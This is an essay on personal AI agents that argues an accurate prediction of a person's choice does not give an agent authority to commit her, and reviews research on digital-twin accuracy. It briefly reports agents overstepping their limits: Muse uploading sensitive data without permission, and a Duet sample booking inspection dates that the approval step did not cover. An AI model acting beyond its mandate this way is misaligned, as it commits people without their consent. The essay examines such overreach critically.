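# Delegation, representation and the gap between prediction and authority in personal AI agents

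## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a person?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one particular person by buying things, making bookings, sending messages and sometimes bargaining. Most current agents connect a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to a web browser and the person's accounts. The person the agent acts for is the principal, a term from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The company that builds or runs the agent is the provider. Shops, airlines and anyone else the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, including other people's agents, are third parties.

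A good assistant learns both what an employer likes and what the assistant may do in the employer's name. Someone who can guess nearly all of an executive's preferences still has no right to sign the executive's lease. Personal AI agents raise the same problem in software, because providers can keep improving an agent's guesses about what a person wants without settling what the agent may do for that person.

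### What personal agents do today

Personal agents became a mass consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Meta released an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents the agent as proactively helping people with their goals. Muse's simple tasks include sending an email and booking travel, and its long ones include setting up a new business (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can also fill out forms and negotiate. People downloaded it over 10 million times in little more than a month, according to Sensor Tower figures in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. The same article describes Instinct, a startup's agent that users text like a friend. Instinct checks them into flights, hunts for sold-out concert tickets and arranges dinners. The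 startup says about 40% of users connect a credit card within three weeks.

Rival agents soon appeared. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, began testing Claude Duet in October. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* says it schedules meetings, drafts job postings and makes purchases for professionals and small business owners. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its agents dots. In December, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that subscribers worldwide to one of its standard paid plans could use them.

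In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a reporter describes spending two weeks giving household errands to two AI agents, Muse and dots. After repeated failures, dots booked a table at a 12-seat restaurant where other diners had always taken every slot first. Muse answered eight childcare job postings on behalf of the family's former nanny while the reporter loaded groceries into a car, and two parents replied within the hour. Dots failed at the same task because its browser kept breaking down. Both agents found a set of tires for $80 less than a local shop's price, then wrote to the shop, which agreed to match the lower price.

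Meta employees who tested Muse before its release gave similarly mixed accounts. They said that it had arranged holiday logistics well but had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. Downloads have not yet led to much spending. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that the delivery firm DoorDash and the ride-hailing firm Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents.

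Current products mostly need the person's approval before they spend money. Users of Duet must approve each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. OpenAI's payment feature lets users review the items and the total, then approve with a face scan or a fingerprint. But Financial Express reports that OpenAI also plans to let people set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, so that the agent can complete them more autonomously. Someone would then have to work out what the advance approval covered.

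### One holiday, three questions

PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives a good example in a story about a protocol for recording what agents agree to. A person tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent must still choose the airline and decide whether to accept a nonrefundable fare, whether to add travel insurance and whether to split the trip across several charges. PYMNTS says the traveller has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes to stay within it.

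That seems right but is incomplete. Someone who says "book" has asked for a purchase, and an agent can't make one without settling some of these details, so the instruction must authorize it to settle some of them. How much the instruction authorizes is hard to say, partly because each choice raises three different questions that people don't usually separate in ordinary talk.

An AI agent arranging a trip for someone, its principal, faces three questions. The first is what the traveller would choose. A prediction answers this question by estimating what the principal would choose, say or approve. The second is what would be good for her, meaning what serves her interests in money, health, time and the success of the trip, whether or not she agrees. The third is what the agent may commit her to. To commit someone is to place them under an obligation or to give up one of their rights, as a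 nonrefundable booking gives up the chance of a refund. Authority is the entitlement to act so that the result counts as the principal's own act or commitment. The principal grants authority by giving a mandate, whose scope is the set of actions it covers.

The answers usually agree. If an agent books a cheap direct flight at a convenient hour, on an airline the traveller likes, after she has told it to go ahead, the booking is what she would have chosen, good for her and within the agent's mandate. But small changes to the facts are enough to make the answers differ.

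Suppose a traveller has bought the cheapest nonrefundable ticket on each of her last nine trips and would do so again if her agent asked. The fare serves her badly, because her employer keeps moving her leave and she has already lost the price of two such tickets this year. She has also told the agent to show her any fare before paying for it. If the agent bought the ticket without showing her, it would have predicted her choice correctly but acted against her interests and without her authority.

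Suppose she has a heart condition, is traveling to a country with expensive hospitals, and can buy insurance for $70. Any sensible friend would urge her to buy it. She has refused insurance on every previous trip and would refuse it again, and her instruction covered only flights and a hotel. Buying the policy would be good for her, but it would go against what she would choose and exceed what she allowed.

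An agent can act within its authority and still do something the person would never have chosen. Suppose a traveler tells her agent to book any flight that arrives by Saturday, and it picks one with a nine-hour overnight layover when a direct flight costs the same. She gains nothing from the layover, but she left the choice to the agent, and this flight arrives by Saturday. She can fairly complain about how the agent used its discretion, but not that it acted without authority.

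It is less clear whether the agent may split the charges. She has probably never thought about it, so there may be no settled preference to predict. Several charges might mean extra card fees, or a more tedious refund if the trip falls through. The answer depends on whether "under $3,000" meant a ceiling on the total or a single payment below that amount. Her past bookings and the way most people talk about budgets can help the agent predict which she meant, but they are evidence about a permission she has already given. The case suggests that prediction can help interpret a grant of authority but cannot create one. That claim will be harder to defend when the traveller can't be reached and the last seats are selling, or when a request is so trivial that she would find it irritating to be asked.

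Users appear to care whether an agent had permission for what it did, even when the result is good. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", in which people often regret that an agent overstepped the limits they had in mind, even when its final output rates as a success. Such regret can't establish who was entitled to do what, but it counts against the idea that people care only about the outcome.

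At least one provider's product partly separates predicting what a user wants from having the authority to do it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an automated check, separate from the model doing the task, that assesses whether each action matches what the user intends. For payments and certain other acts, Duet also needs the user's approval, which it seeks by showing the proposed action, its destination and its content. An estimate of what the user wants is therefore not enough to authorize those acts. The user's permission is not always sufficient either, because the provider bars Duet from trading securities or moving money between bank accounts even when the user approves.

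### The roles an agent might fill

How much authority an agent needs depends on its role, and every role on offer has a human counterpart.

An AI agent may be only a tool. If a traveller asks it for fares, then chooses one and books it herself, the software has done about as much as a typist taking dictation. It has not acted for her, so she does not need to authorize it.

A messenger carries a decision that someone else has made, like a friend sent to the counter to ask for two seats on the nine o'clock train. Much of today's agent commerce works this way at the moment of payment. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a booking in which the customer confirmed the flight and the fare, and the payment system linked that approval to the transaction. If the details had not matched, the payment would have stopped, and any further purchase would have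 required a new approval. The agent's authority as a messenger is narrow and easy to check, but its influence may be wider because it also searched for the flight that the customer approved.

A delegate with discretion receives a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it, like an assistant told to find a decent hotel near the conference. The restaurant booking was a small and simple case, because the reporter had told both agents that they could take any available table. The $3,000 holiday is larger and less clear-cut. Mittal and colleagues regard handing over discretion as unavoidable, since people give agents tasks in brief, everyday language and leave the method open. On that view, almost any task worth delegating involves discretion, whether or not the user notices granting it.

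Representatives have discretion too, but they act for someone under authorization and are accountable for how they do it. A lawyer negotiating a settlement, for example, speaks for the client to the other side and must afterwards justify to the client what he or she said. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the word "representative" to software in a more modest sense. They ask whether an account holder on a digital platform should be free to let an automated proxy operate the account as the user's representative, rather than as its new owner. The user can withdraw the authority at any time, and the agent can't do anything in the account that the user couldn't. This makes clear whose rights the agent is exercising, but leaves open what it owes the user in exercising them and whether software can be accountable for anything.

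A surrogate decides for someone who cannot, as a daughter may for an unconscious father. Surrogates often have to work out what the person would have wanted, because the person cannot say. An agent that chooses the holiday traveller's fare by consulting a model of her preferences is using the same method, although it could ask her on her phone.

A single product can change roles within minutes. Anthropic's product page *Claude Duet* includes a sample conversation with the owner of a growing café business. The agent fills in the form for a county health permit and pays the $640 fee after the owner approves it. Up to this point, it acts as a messenger. The agent then reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. Nothing in the sample shows the owner approving those dates. Perhaps no owner would mind, but the agent has moved from carrying out a decision to making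 one, and the approval step covered only the payment.

### From instructions to inferred wishes

A traveller who says "book me a holiday for under $3,000" tells the agent what she wants and gives it authority to book it. When digital assistants only followed instructions, evidence of what a person wanted and authority to act on it nearly always came together, so there was little practical reason to separate them.

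A personalized agent also acts on wishes the user hasn't stated, which it infers from email, calendars, past purchases and remembered conversations. Inferring a wish doesn't give the agent permission to act on it. OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", and Duet can look through a user's accounts every few hours for things to do. Ortutay describes how an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, figure out what the user might want to say and send the reply on its own. Such a reply can accept a deadline or a price on the user's behalf.

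OpenAI's own examples still include user approval. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. But approvals require attention, and Anthropic told Help Net Security that too many requests lead people to tap through them without adequate thought. A provider therefore has good reason to ask less often, and as its predictions improve, each question looks more like a waste of the user's time. Suppose the traveller's agent finds an invitation to an old friend's wedding in Lisbon, sees that she has kept the week free, and puts together flights and a hotel for $2,600. She would almost certainly say yes, but she has not asked for a holiday or been asked whether she wants one.

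## Why is an accurate prediction of a choice not the choice itself?

If the traveller agreed to the Lisbon trip, her agreement would permit the agent to spend her money, and once the airline accepted the booking, she would owe the fare. The agent may be almost certain that she would agree, but its prediction creates neither the permission nor the obligation to pay, because those depend on what people do when they consent or promise.

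### How a promise creates a duty

Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport takes on a duty to do so. If she lets a neighbour borrow her car, the neighbour no longer wrongs her by driving it. Both acts use what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change duties and rights by an act intended to change them. According to Murphy's *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea in 1972 by extending one that lawyers already used for contracts and wills.

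Many acts, such as moving house or assaulting a stranger, change a person's legal duties without exercising a legal power. Raz argued that an act exercises a normative power only if the reason it changes duties is that it is desirable for people to be able to change them that way when they want to. Signing a will passes this test, since people sign wills to decide who gets their property. An assault does not, because the attacker owes compensation whether or not he wanted to.

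Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, describes exercising a normative power as willing that something be the case through that very act of willing. Someone who promises to wash a friend's car intends the promise itself, not a law about clean cars, to give her a reason to wash it. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, adds that making the promise is part of what it is to have the duty, not a cause of the duty in the way that a push causes a door to open.

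When a person buys, promises or consents, she changes what she owes by doing something in order to change it. A forecast that she would do so can be true even if she never does, so its truth doesn't change her duties or rights. Making the forecast more accurate wouldn't change them either. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares the opposite view to the thought that a runner who lost should get the medal because she would have won under other conditions.

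Philosophers disagree about why people have these powers. In an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Victor Tadros rejects accounts that explain the powers by their usefulness. He suggests that they arise because it can be appropriate for a person to respond to a decision by limiting their freedom. The dispute matters little for prediction, because his account also requires a decision.

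The best-known statement of the argument concerns politics. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would agree to in the "original position", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a hypothetical perspective from which representatives of all adult members of society reach a general agreement. Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If someone signs a contract after miscalculating what is good for him, his signature is still a strong reason to hold him to it, but that reason is missing if he merely would have signed. Similarly, a card player might have accepted various house rules if asked before the game, but that doesn't make it fair to enforce them against him now.

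Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*. What people would agree to may well help show that an arrangement is reasonable. Similarly, a forecast may show that the Lisbon trip suits the traveller, but it doesn't show that she has bought it.

### The perfect predictor

Real models make mistakes, which is one good reason to ask the traveller. That reason would weaken as models improved, so it helps to imagine a model that correctly predicts the traveller's response to every offer.

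Her agent and the airline both have this model. If the airline used it to book her a seat and charge her card without asking, nearly everyone would call the charge unauthorized, even if she would have said yes. So whatever entitles the agent to book, if anything does, must be something other than the accuracy of its prediction. The obvious candidate is that she asked the agent to act for her and never asked the airline.

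A disinterested stranger with the same model would have no more right to charge her card than the airline does, so the airline's conflict of interest doesn't explain what is wrong with the booking. In real life, that conflict would be an excellent reason to distrust the airline's forecasts, but here the airline has booked exactly the seat she would have booked.

She would also lose the power to refuse. If a prediction that she would say yes counted as a yes, she would owe the fare before she had heard of the flight, and saying no would be trying to get out of a debt. This is a loss even if she would have said yes, because people can have good reason to keep a power that they don't expect to use. A tenant who likes having visitors can still object if her landlord gives keys to everyone she would have let in.

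A choice also happens at a particular time, and an accurate prediction can come before it. Suppose a model correctly predicts at nine o'clock that a shopper will buy a coat at noon. Until she pays, she owes nothing and can put the coat back, even though the prediction is correct. If the prediction counted as the purchase, she would owe the money three hours early and lose the chance to reconsider.

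Her answer may also depend on how and when she is asked. She might agree to the Lisbon trip on payday but decline it the morning after her boiler broke, or agree if she saw the hotel first but decline if she saw the total price first. A perfect model would predict each answer correctly, but it couldn't determine which one counted as hers. Whoever ran the model would decide that by choosing how and when to ask.

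A perfect model would predict even out-of-character choices, such as a cautious woman buying a one-way ticket to Patagonia. But if the shop or her agent had already bought the ticket, she could no longer be the one to do it. Existing models rely on past behaviour, which makes such choices look unlikely. They can also change the preferences they are supposed to predict. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that a recommender system can become more accurate by shifting people's preferences towards its predictions. For example, a viewer who settles for the films at the top of the list may come to like that sort of film through seeing more of them. A high accuracy score might then partly reflect the system's influence on her.

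### When hypothetical consent matters

Enoch gives the best reasons for thinking that this argument can go too far. He starts with cases in which what a person would have agreed to does seem to matter. In one, a man wants to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander sees the danger but shares no language with him, and an interpreter would take too long to arrive, so the bystander holds him back by force. Such force normally requires consent, which the man is actively withholding. Still, the bystander may well be acting permissibly, and a natural explanation is that the man would have agreed, or changed his plans, if he had known the bridge was unstable.

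One could say that the danger alone justifies stopping the man. He would agree to be stopped because he wants to live, and that seems reason enough to stop him. Enoch generalizes this into an objection to justifying acts by hypothetical consent. If an act is permissible because someone would consent to it, and she would consent because of certain underlying reasons, then the act is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification.

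His answer borrows from the philosophy of science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If some biological effect occurs whenever a substance is soluble, then solubility explains the effect better than any one of the structures does. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have accepted a blood transfusion out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If a doctor may treat her whichever reason she would have had, then the fact that she would have accepted justifies the treatment. The bridge case seems to work the same way. A man who knew that the bridge was rotten and wanted to cross anyway would be in just as much danger, but holding him back would be much harder to justify.

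Predicting a yes or a no doesn't capture what matters in Enoch's cases. He describes two unconscious patients who need transfusions and would refuse them if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the patient who fears needles. He finds it at least more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist, though he isn't sure that it would be wrong. Her refusal expresses a commitment that she endorses and regards as part of who she is, while the other patient may wish he could get rid of his fear. Enoch draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires, as the Christian Scientist does when she wants to keep wanting to refuse.

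Enoch concludes that "autonomy" covers two concerns, non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the say). In his example of sovereignty, his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though he has no deep commitment to salt. Hypothetical consent can sometimes meet the concern for non-alienation, because treating someone as her commitments require is one way of respecting those commitments. But it can't meet the concern for sovereignty, because if the salt is his to decide about, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions.

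For personal agents, it matters a great deal whether an act raises a concern about sovereignty or about non-alienation. Enoch remarks in a footnote that contracts seem to have much more to do with sovereignty. Booking a flight or starting a subscription makes a contract, so his defence of hypothetical consent offers little support for the acts that most plainly commit people. It offers more support for acts like the bystander's. An agent that held back a payment to a fake hotel website while its user slept would prevent a harm she hadn't noticed, and she could decide about the payment when she woke. But if the bystander had also bought a ferry ticket in the man's name, the state of the bridge wouldn't explain why the man should owe the fare.

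Another difficulty for an agent that learns from behaviour is that people don't always act on their deeper commitments. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as committed as anyone but who, if awake, would have given in to the wish to live and asked for a transfusion. What he would say conflicts with what he is committed to, and Enoch admits that he doesn't know which should take priority. A traveller who has resolved to fly less but can't resist a cheap fare has a milder version of this conflict. A model built from her bookings would predict that she buys the ticket. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent gets its moral weight mostly from a person's deeper commitments, and the traveller's bookings may be poor evidence of hers.

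### Could a society let predictions count?

Murphy denies that people have natural normative powers, meaning powers that exist without social rules. Raz held that people have a normative power if it is desirable for them to have it. Murphy thinks this confuses moral reasoning with legislation. Lawmakers can sensibly ask which rules would be good to have because they can then enact and enforce them, but a moral philosopher who shows that a power would be useful hasn't shown that it exists. Murphy follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that promises matter morally because the practice of promising is socially valuable.

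If Hume and Murphy are right, people can commit themselves by saying "I promise" only because of a convention, and conventions can change. Perhaps a society could adopt a convention under which a good enough forecast of people's choices commits them too. Murphy's account of legal powers makes this easier to imagine, because he holds that such powers exist whenever the law provides for them, whether or not they are a good idea. Inheritance law already does something a little similar when someone dies without a will, dividing the property by fixed rules based partly on a general guess about what most people would want.

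In *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, Laitinen argues that some normative powers, such as the power to promise, don't depend on institutions. Two tired strangers meet in a desert, beyond the reach of any institution. One promises to fetch water for both of them but brings none back for the other, who by then may be too weak to go himself. Laitinen argues that the promise gave the first stranger an extra reason to bring the water.

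The case is less decisive than it looks, because the second stranger relied on the offer in staying behind. Murphy accepts that people have a natural duty not to lead someone to rely on them and then fail that person. In his example, taken from Neil MacCormick, a man lowers a rope to someone about to be caught by the tide. The person below waits for the rope instead of running for the path, so the man at the top must not drop it.

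To test whether a promise binds on its own, we need a case in which no one has relied on it. Murphy describes two neighbours, Bert and Kurt, who agree one Sunday to help with each other's harvests. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him after all, and he calls off the deal before Bert has lost anything. Murphy argues that, considering only the two men's interests, it is hard to see why Kurt should have to help Bert. Many people would still say that Kurt broke his word. Murphy can reply that they are applying a convention they have known since childhood, and the example can't show who is right.

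The airline with the perfect model couldn't support its case by appealing to reliance. Even if it kept a seat for the traveller because of its forecast, she did nothing to induce it to do so. The airline would need an actual convention, and that would have to include much more than an accurate model.

Murphy quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who says promising requires rules under which certain words create an obligation. The people who use those words must be sane, understand their position and be free from various sorts of pressure. A rule that made forecasts binding would need comparable conditions. It would have to specify whose model counted, which question the model had to answer, when the person became liable and who paid for mistakes. People would have to know that the rule applied to them and be able to say no before anyone relied on the forecast. Without these conditions,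 the airline, the agent and the traveller's mother could each forecast the traveller's choice, and nobody could tell whether the traveller had bought the ticket.

The rule would also have to be a good one. Chang points out that murderous thieves have a norm against informing on each other, and that this gives nobody a genuine reason to keep quiet. A practice needs some justification before its norms give people reasons. A rule that let a pharmacy renew a routine prescription based on a forecast of the patient's choice might be justifiable if the patient could easily send it back. A similar rule for buying houses would be much harder to justify.

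Even under a justified rule, the traveller would owe the fare because of the rule, or because she had signed up to it. The same forecast wouldn't commit anyone in a country without the rule. Murphy's view therefore qualifies the central claim but doesn't refute it. Prediction can't create authority by itself, but a society could in principle create a rule that gives a prediction authority.

Murphy is also less sceptical about consent than about promising. He sees no need to treat consent as a separate power, because a right not to be touched is already a right to decide who touches you. This view doesn't support treating a prediction as consent, since a correct guess about someone's decision still isn't her decision.

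### Choices that the person has yet to settle

The perfect predictor is easiest to imagine when a person's existing values already favour one option. Villiger asks how far AI can help a rational person choose when those values don't favour one. He assumes an unbiased AI that draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so the limits he finds don't depend on the faults of current systems.

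Villiger works with expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice. For each option, the person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each one (v) by its probability (p), and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

She then takes the option with the highest total. Villiger calls a choice easy if she can in principle rank her options in this way. Choosing between two flights to the same city will usually be easy in this sense. AI can help with easy choices by finding options quickly and improving her estimates, just as a weather app helps her decide whether to carry an umbrella. AI can also predict her preferences directly. A recommended film may not be the best one available, but taking the recommendation can still be rational if the likely improvement would not justify more searching.

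Villiger takes his account of hard choices from Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a physician, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. If the two careers were equally good, tossing a coin would be fine, but for most people it wouldn't be. According to Chang, a person in this position can commit to one option by putting her will behind some feature of it, which creates a new reason to choose it. She can also drift, picking an option without endorsing anything about it. An AI might suggest considerations she hadn't thought of, but on Villiger's view these become her reasons only if she recognizes and adopts them.

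Records of behaviour can't easily show which choices were hard. Someone who has committed to tennis over soccer will keep choosing tennis, as she would if she had always preferred it, while someone who drifted into tennis may play soccer next week, as she would if she were indifferent. Villiger worries that an AI trained on such records will mistake hard choices for easy ones and rank the options for people who could have committed to one. As a partial remedy, he suggests programming the system to flag a possible hard choice when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well.

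A perfect model might still foresee that a student will choose medicine. But if Chang is right, the reason that makes medicine the better choice for her doesn't exist until she commits to it, so the model can't find it among her existing values. An agent that enrolled her because of the forecast would skip the commitment that creates this reason. Chang's account is controversial. Some philosophers think that choices like this are hard only because people lack information. If they are right, a better model might find the answer.

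Villiger's last category comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls a choice transformative when people can't know what an outcome is like for them until they experience it. Paul's standard example is having a child. Parenthood may also change what someone values, so that a person who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home.

Villiger argues that AI can't fill this gap. A model could use reports from parents who resemble her, but then the values would be theirs. It could use her own data instead, such as how often she watches videos of babies, but those data don't record what parenthood is like for her. The model would need a generalization to make a forecast from them, for example that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more. Utility also has no natural zero or unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so she can't interpret another parent's score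 of 80 unless two points on that parent's scale are matched to two points on her own. Villiger doubts that anyone can supply those matching points.

This part of his argument seems open to challenge, because a forecast drawn from other people's experience might still be accurate. Villiger's better argument is that, even with accurate forecasts, someone would have to decide how much weight to give her present preferences and how much to give those of the parent she would become, and no data can determine that. The same problem affects the defence that an agent may act without asking because the person will be glad afterwards. Having a child may give her the values that lead her to approve of having had one.

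### When the agent can't ask

A prediction is evidence about a choice, and its moral weight depends heavily on whether the person can answer for herself. Enoch observes that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious. She can't decide anything, so a doctor who relies on a prediction isn't overriding her decision, and doctors have long made decisions for patients in her position. If she is awake, the doctor can ask her, and using a prediction instead would take the decision away from her.

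Even a confident prediction that someone would say yes can leave out something they care about. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague is away from the office. The colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An agent with a perfect model of him would predict both reactions, and his willingness to lend the book wouldn't make his resentment unreasonable.

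Very small intrusions are easier to defend. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch the case of a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop. It seems fine to wake him with a gentle touch, because he would plausibly have agreed to it. The touch is brief and for his benefit, and once awake he can decide what to do.

Buying a holiday is a much bigger step. If the Lisbon fare expires at midnight while the traveller is on a flight without internet access, her agent can't reach her, and its forecast becomes the best evidence anyone has of what she wants. But being unable to reach her doesn't entitle the agent to buy the ticket, just as it wouldn't entitle the airline to sell her a seat. The agent would need authority from her beforehand, perhaps an instruction broad enough to cover such a trip, and her habits might help it work out how broad the instruction was. If the airline offered a free hold that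 expired automatically, the agent could take it on much weaker grounds, because she would owe nothing and could still decide whether to go when she landed.

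## How well can a system predict one particular person?

The closest thing researchers have to a perfect model of the traveller is a digital twin, a model built from one person's data to answer new questions as that person would. To make one, they usually give a language model a long record of the person's interview or survey answers and instruct it to respond as that person. To test it, they hold back some of the answers, ask the twin those questions, and measure how often it gives the person's answer.

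### Building and scoring a twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

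The repeat matters because people often answer the same question differently the second time. These participants repeated their own General Social Survey answers only 79.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report normalized accuracy, which divides the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's retest accuracy

In an early version of the study, this figure was 85%. In a later version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, twins given both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8% of people's answers, for a normalized accuracy of about 92%.

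In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released the public dataset that many later studies use. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and handling of money, including whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. They held out 88 of these questions for testing and later asked people those questions again. The basic twins scored 71.7% and the people themselves scored 81.7%, which gives the twins a normalized accuracy of about 87.7%.

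That sounds close to human consistency, but a personal agent has to make many choices in a row. If each of ten choices has an independent 71.7% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.717¹⁰ ≈ 0.036

If the agent's 71.7% score were its chance of getting each answer right, it would get all ten right less than 4% of the time. By the same calculation, a person would repeat all ten of her own answers only about 13% of the time. These figures are rough because real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes ten right answers in a row more common. The score also gives partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.83, so the share of exactly right answers may be well below 71.7%.

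Normalized accuracy can also make a weak predictor look good. Random guessing scored 59.2% on the same questions, which is 72% of the retest score. The twins covered a little over half the distance between random guessing and the retest score. Dividing by the retest score also treats every changed answer as noise. If a traveller refuses insurance in March and accepts it in April, she may have changed her mind, and an agent acting for her in April would need to predict the April answer.

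### Knowing the person or knowing people in general

A twin can score well just by predicting the most common answers. If Park and colleagues had predicted the most common answer to each General Social Survey question for everyone, they would have been right 59.3% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts such as age, race and political leaning were right only slightly more often, at 60.4%. The interviews and surveys added about 12 points, so personal information clearly helped in this study.

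Park and colleagues also had the model answer with no information about the person. The demographic twins agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time but with the person they represented only 61%. Twins with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, so tests by other groups are especially useful.

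Some of those tests found much less benefit. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset with their twins on new questions across 19 studies. According to the summary in Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins with the full survey history scored 74.8%, twins with 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

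Predictions can easily be highly accurate but only weakly correlated with what people actually do. If nearly everyone in a town tips between 15% and 20%, a model that always predicts 18% will be close for nearly every diner, but its predictions won't distinguish those who tip more from those who tip less.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured this missing knowledge directly to find out whether researchers could survey fewer people and use twins for the remaining answers. From the Twin-2K-500 data they reconstructed 12 experiments, each comparing the answers of people who saw different versions of a question. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a question describes the outcomes as losses rather than gains. Both the people and the twins did, and the average effect was somewhat larger for the twins.

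The researchers then checked whether, within each version of the question, people who gave unusually high answers had twins who did too. The correlation was 0.003 in the gains-and-losses experiment, and the median across the experiments was 0.028. Shuffling the twins' answers among participants who saw the same version would not have changed the average effect.

Squaring this correlation gives roughly the largest share of statistical uncertainty that the twins could remove. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which gives a share of about 7%, or about the same benefit as surveying 7% more people. Many of these experiments have no obvious connection with personality or background, so there may have been little that the twins could predict. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how political partisans see each other, in which party membership bears directly on the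 answers, and tried newer models on it. Some measures improved, but the improvements did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need.

A pollster may need only the average, but an agent that books for one traveller needs to know how she differs from other travellers. So far, digital twins are much weaker at predicting these differences than at predicting averages.

Digital twins are weaker in some settings than in others. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins of people in a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. They used answers given before 2023 to build the twins and later answers to test them, with 500 people for each task, three language models and four ways of presenting a person's history. On the panel's recurring questions, a model with no personal information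 matched 47.8% of people's answers, and the best twin matched 53.6%. The best designs looked up the person's past answers to similar questions.

Jia and colleagues found that twins came closest to the human pattern of answers on stable matters such as family, politics and religion. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people who give common answers, and worst on subjective questions and for people who give unusual answers. This is a drawback for a personal agent, because people with ordinary tastes need a personal model least.

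Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment gives more reason for optimism. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household panel, which was not designed for this purpose, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Their best twins scored 78.8% with partial credit for near misses, and the highest correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the low correlations are not a limit of the method.

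### What to put in the profile

Personal information may sometimes help so little because the models use it badly. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, replaced each person's raw survey transcript with a three-part profile of their background, way of making decisions, and values and priorities. For 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, the profile raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with another. Most of the gain came from the part on values and priorities, which included budgets, attitudes to risk and willingness to pay, and the gain depended largely on questions about buying products.

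Kinzinger and Hartmann, by contrast, found that when the twins had the full history, raw past answers worked better than a written summary in all three models. So it is still unclear which format is best, and a gain of about one point is small compared with the ten-point gap between the basic twins and the people they copy.

The test closest to a shopping agent's task is in Deng, Ye and Candogan's *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). They asked digital twins whether each of 30 people would buy each of 20 products at the price shown, such as a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43. Each prediction was scored as right or wrong. With the full survey transcript, the twins matched people's first answers 57.3% of the time and their later ones 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

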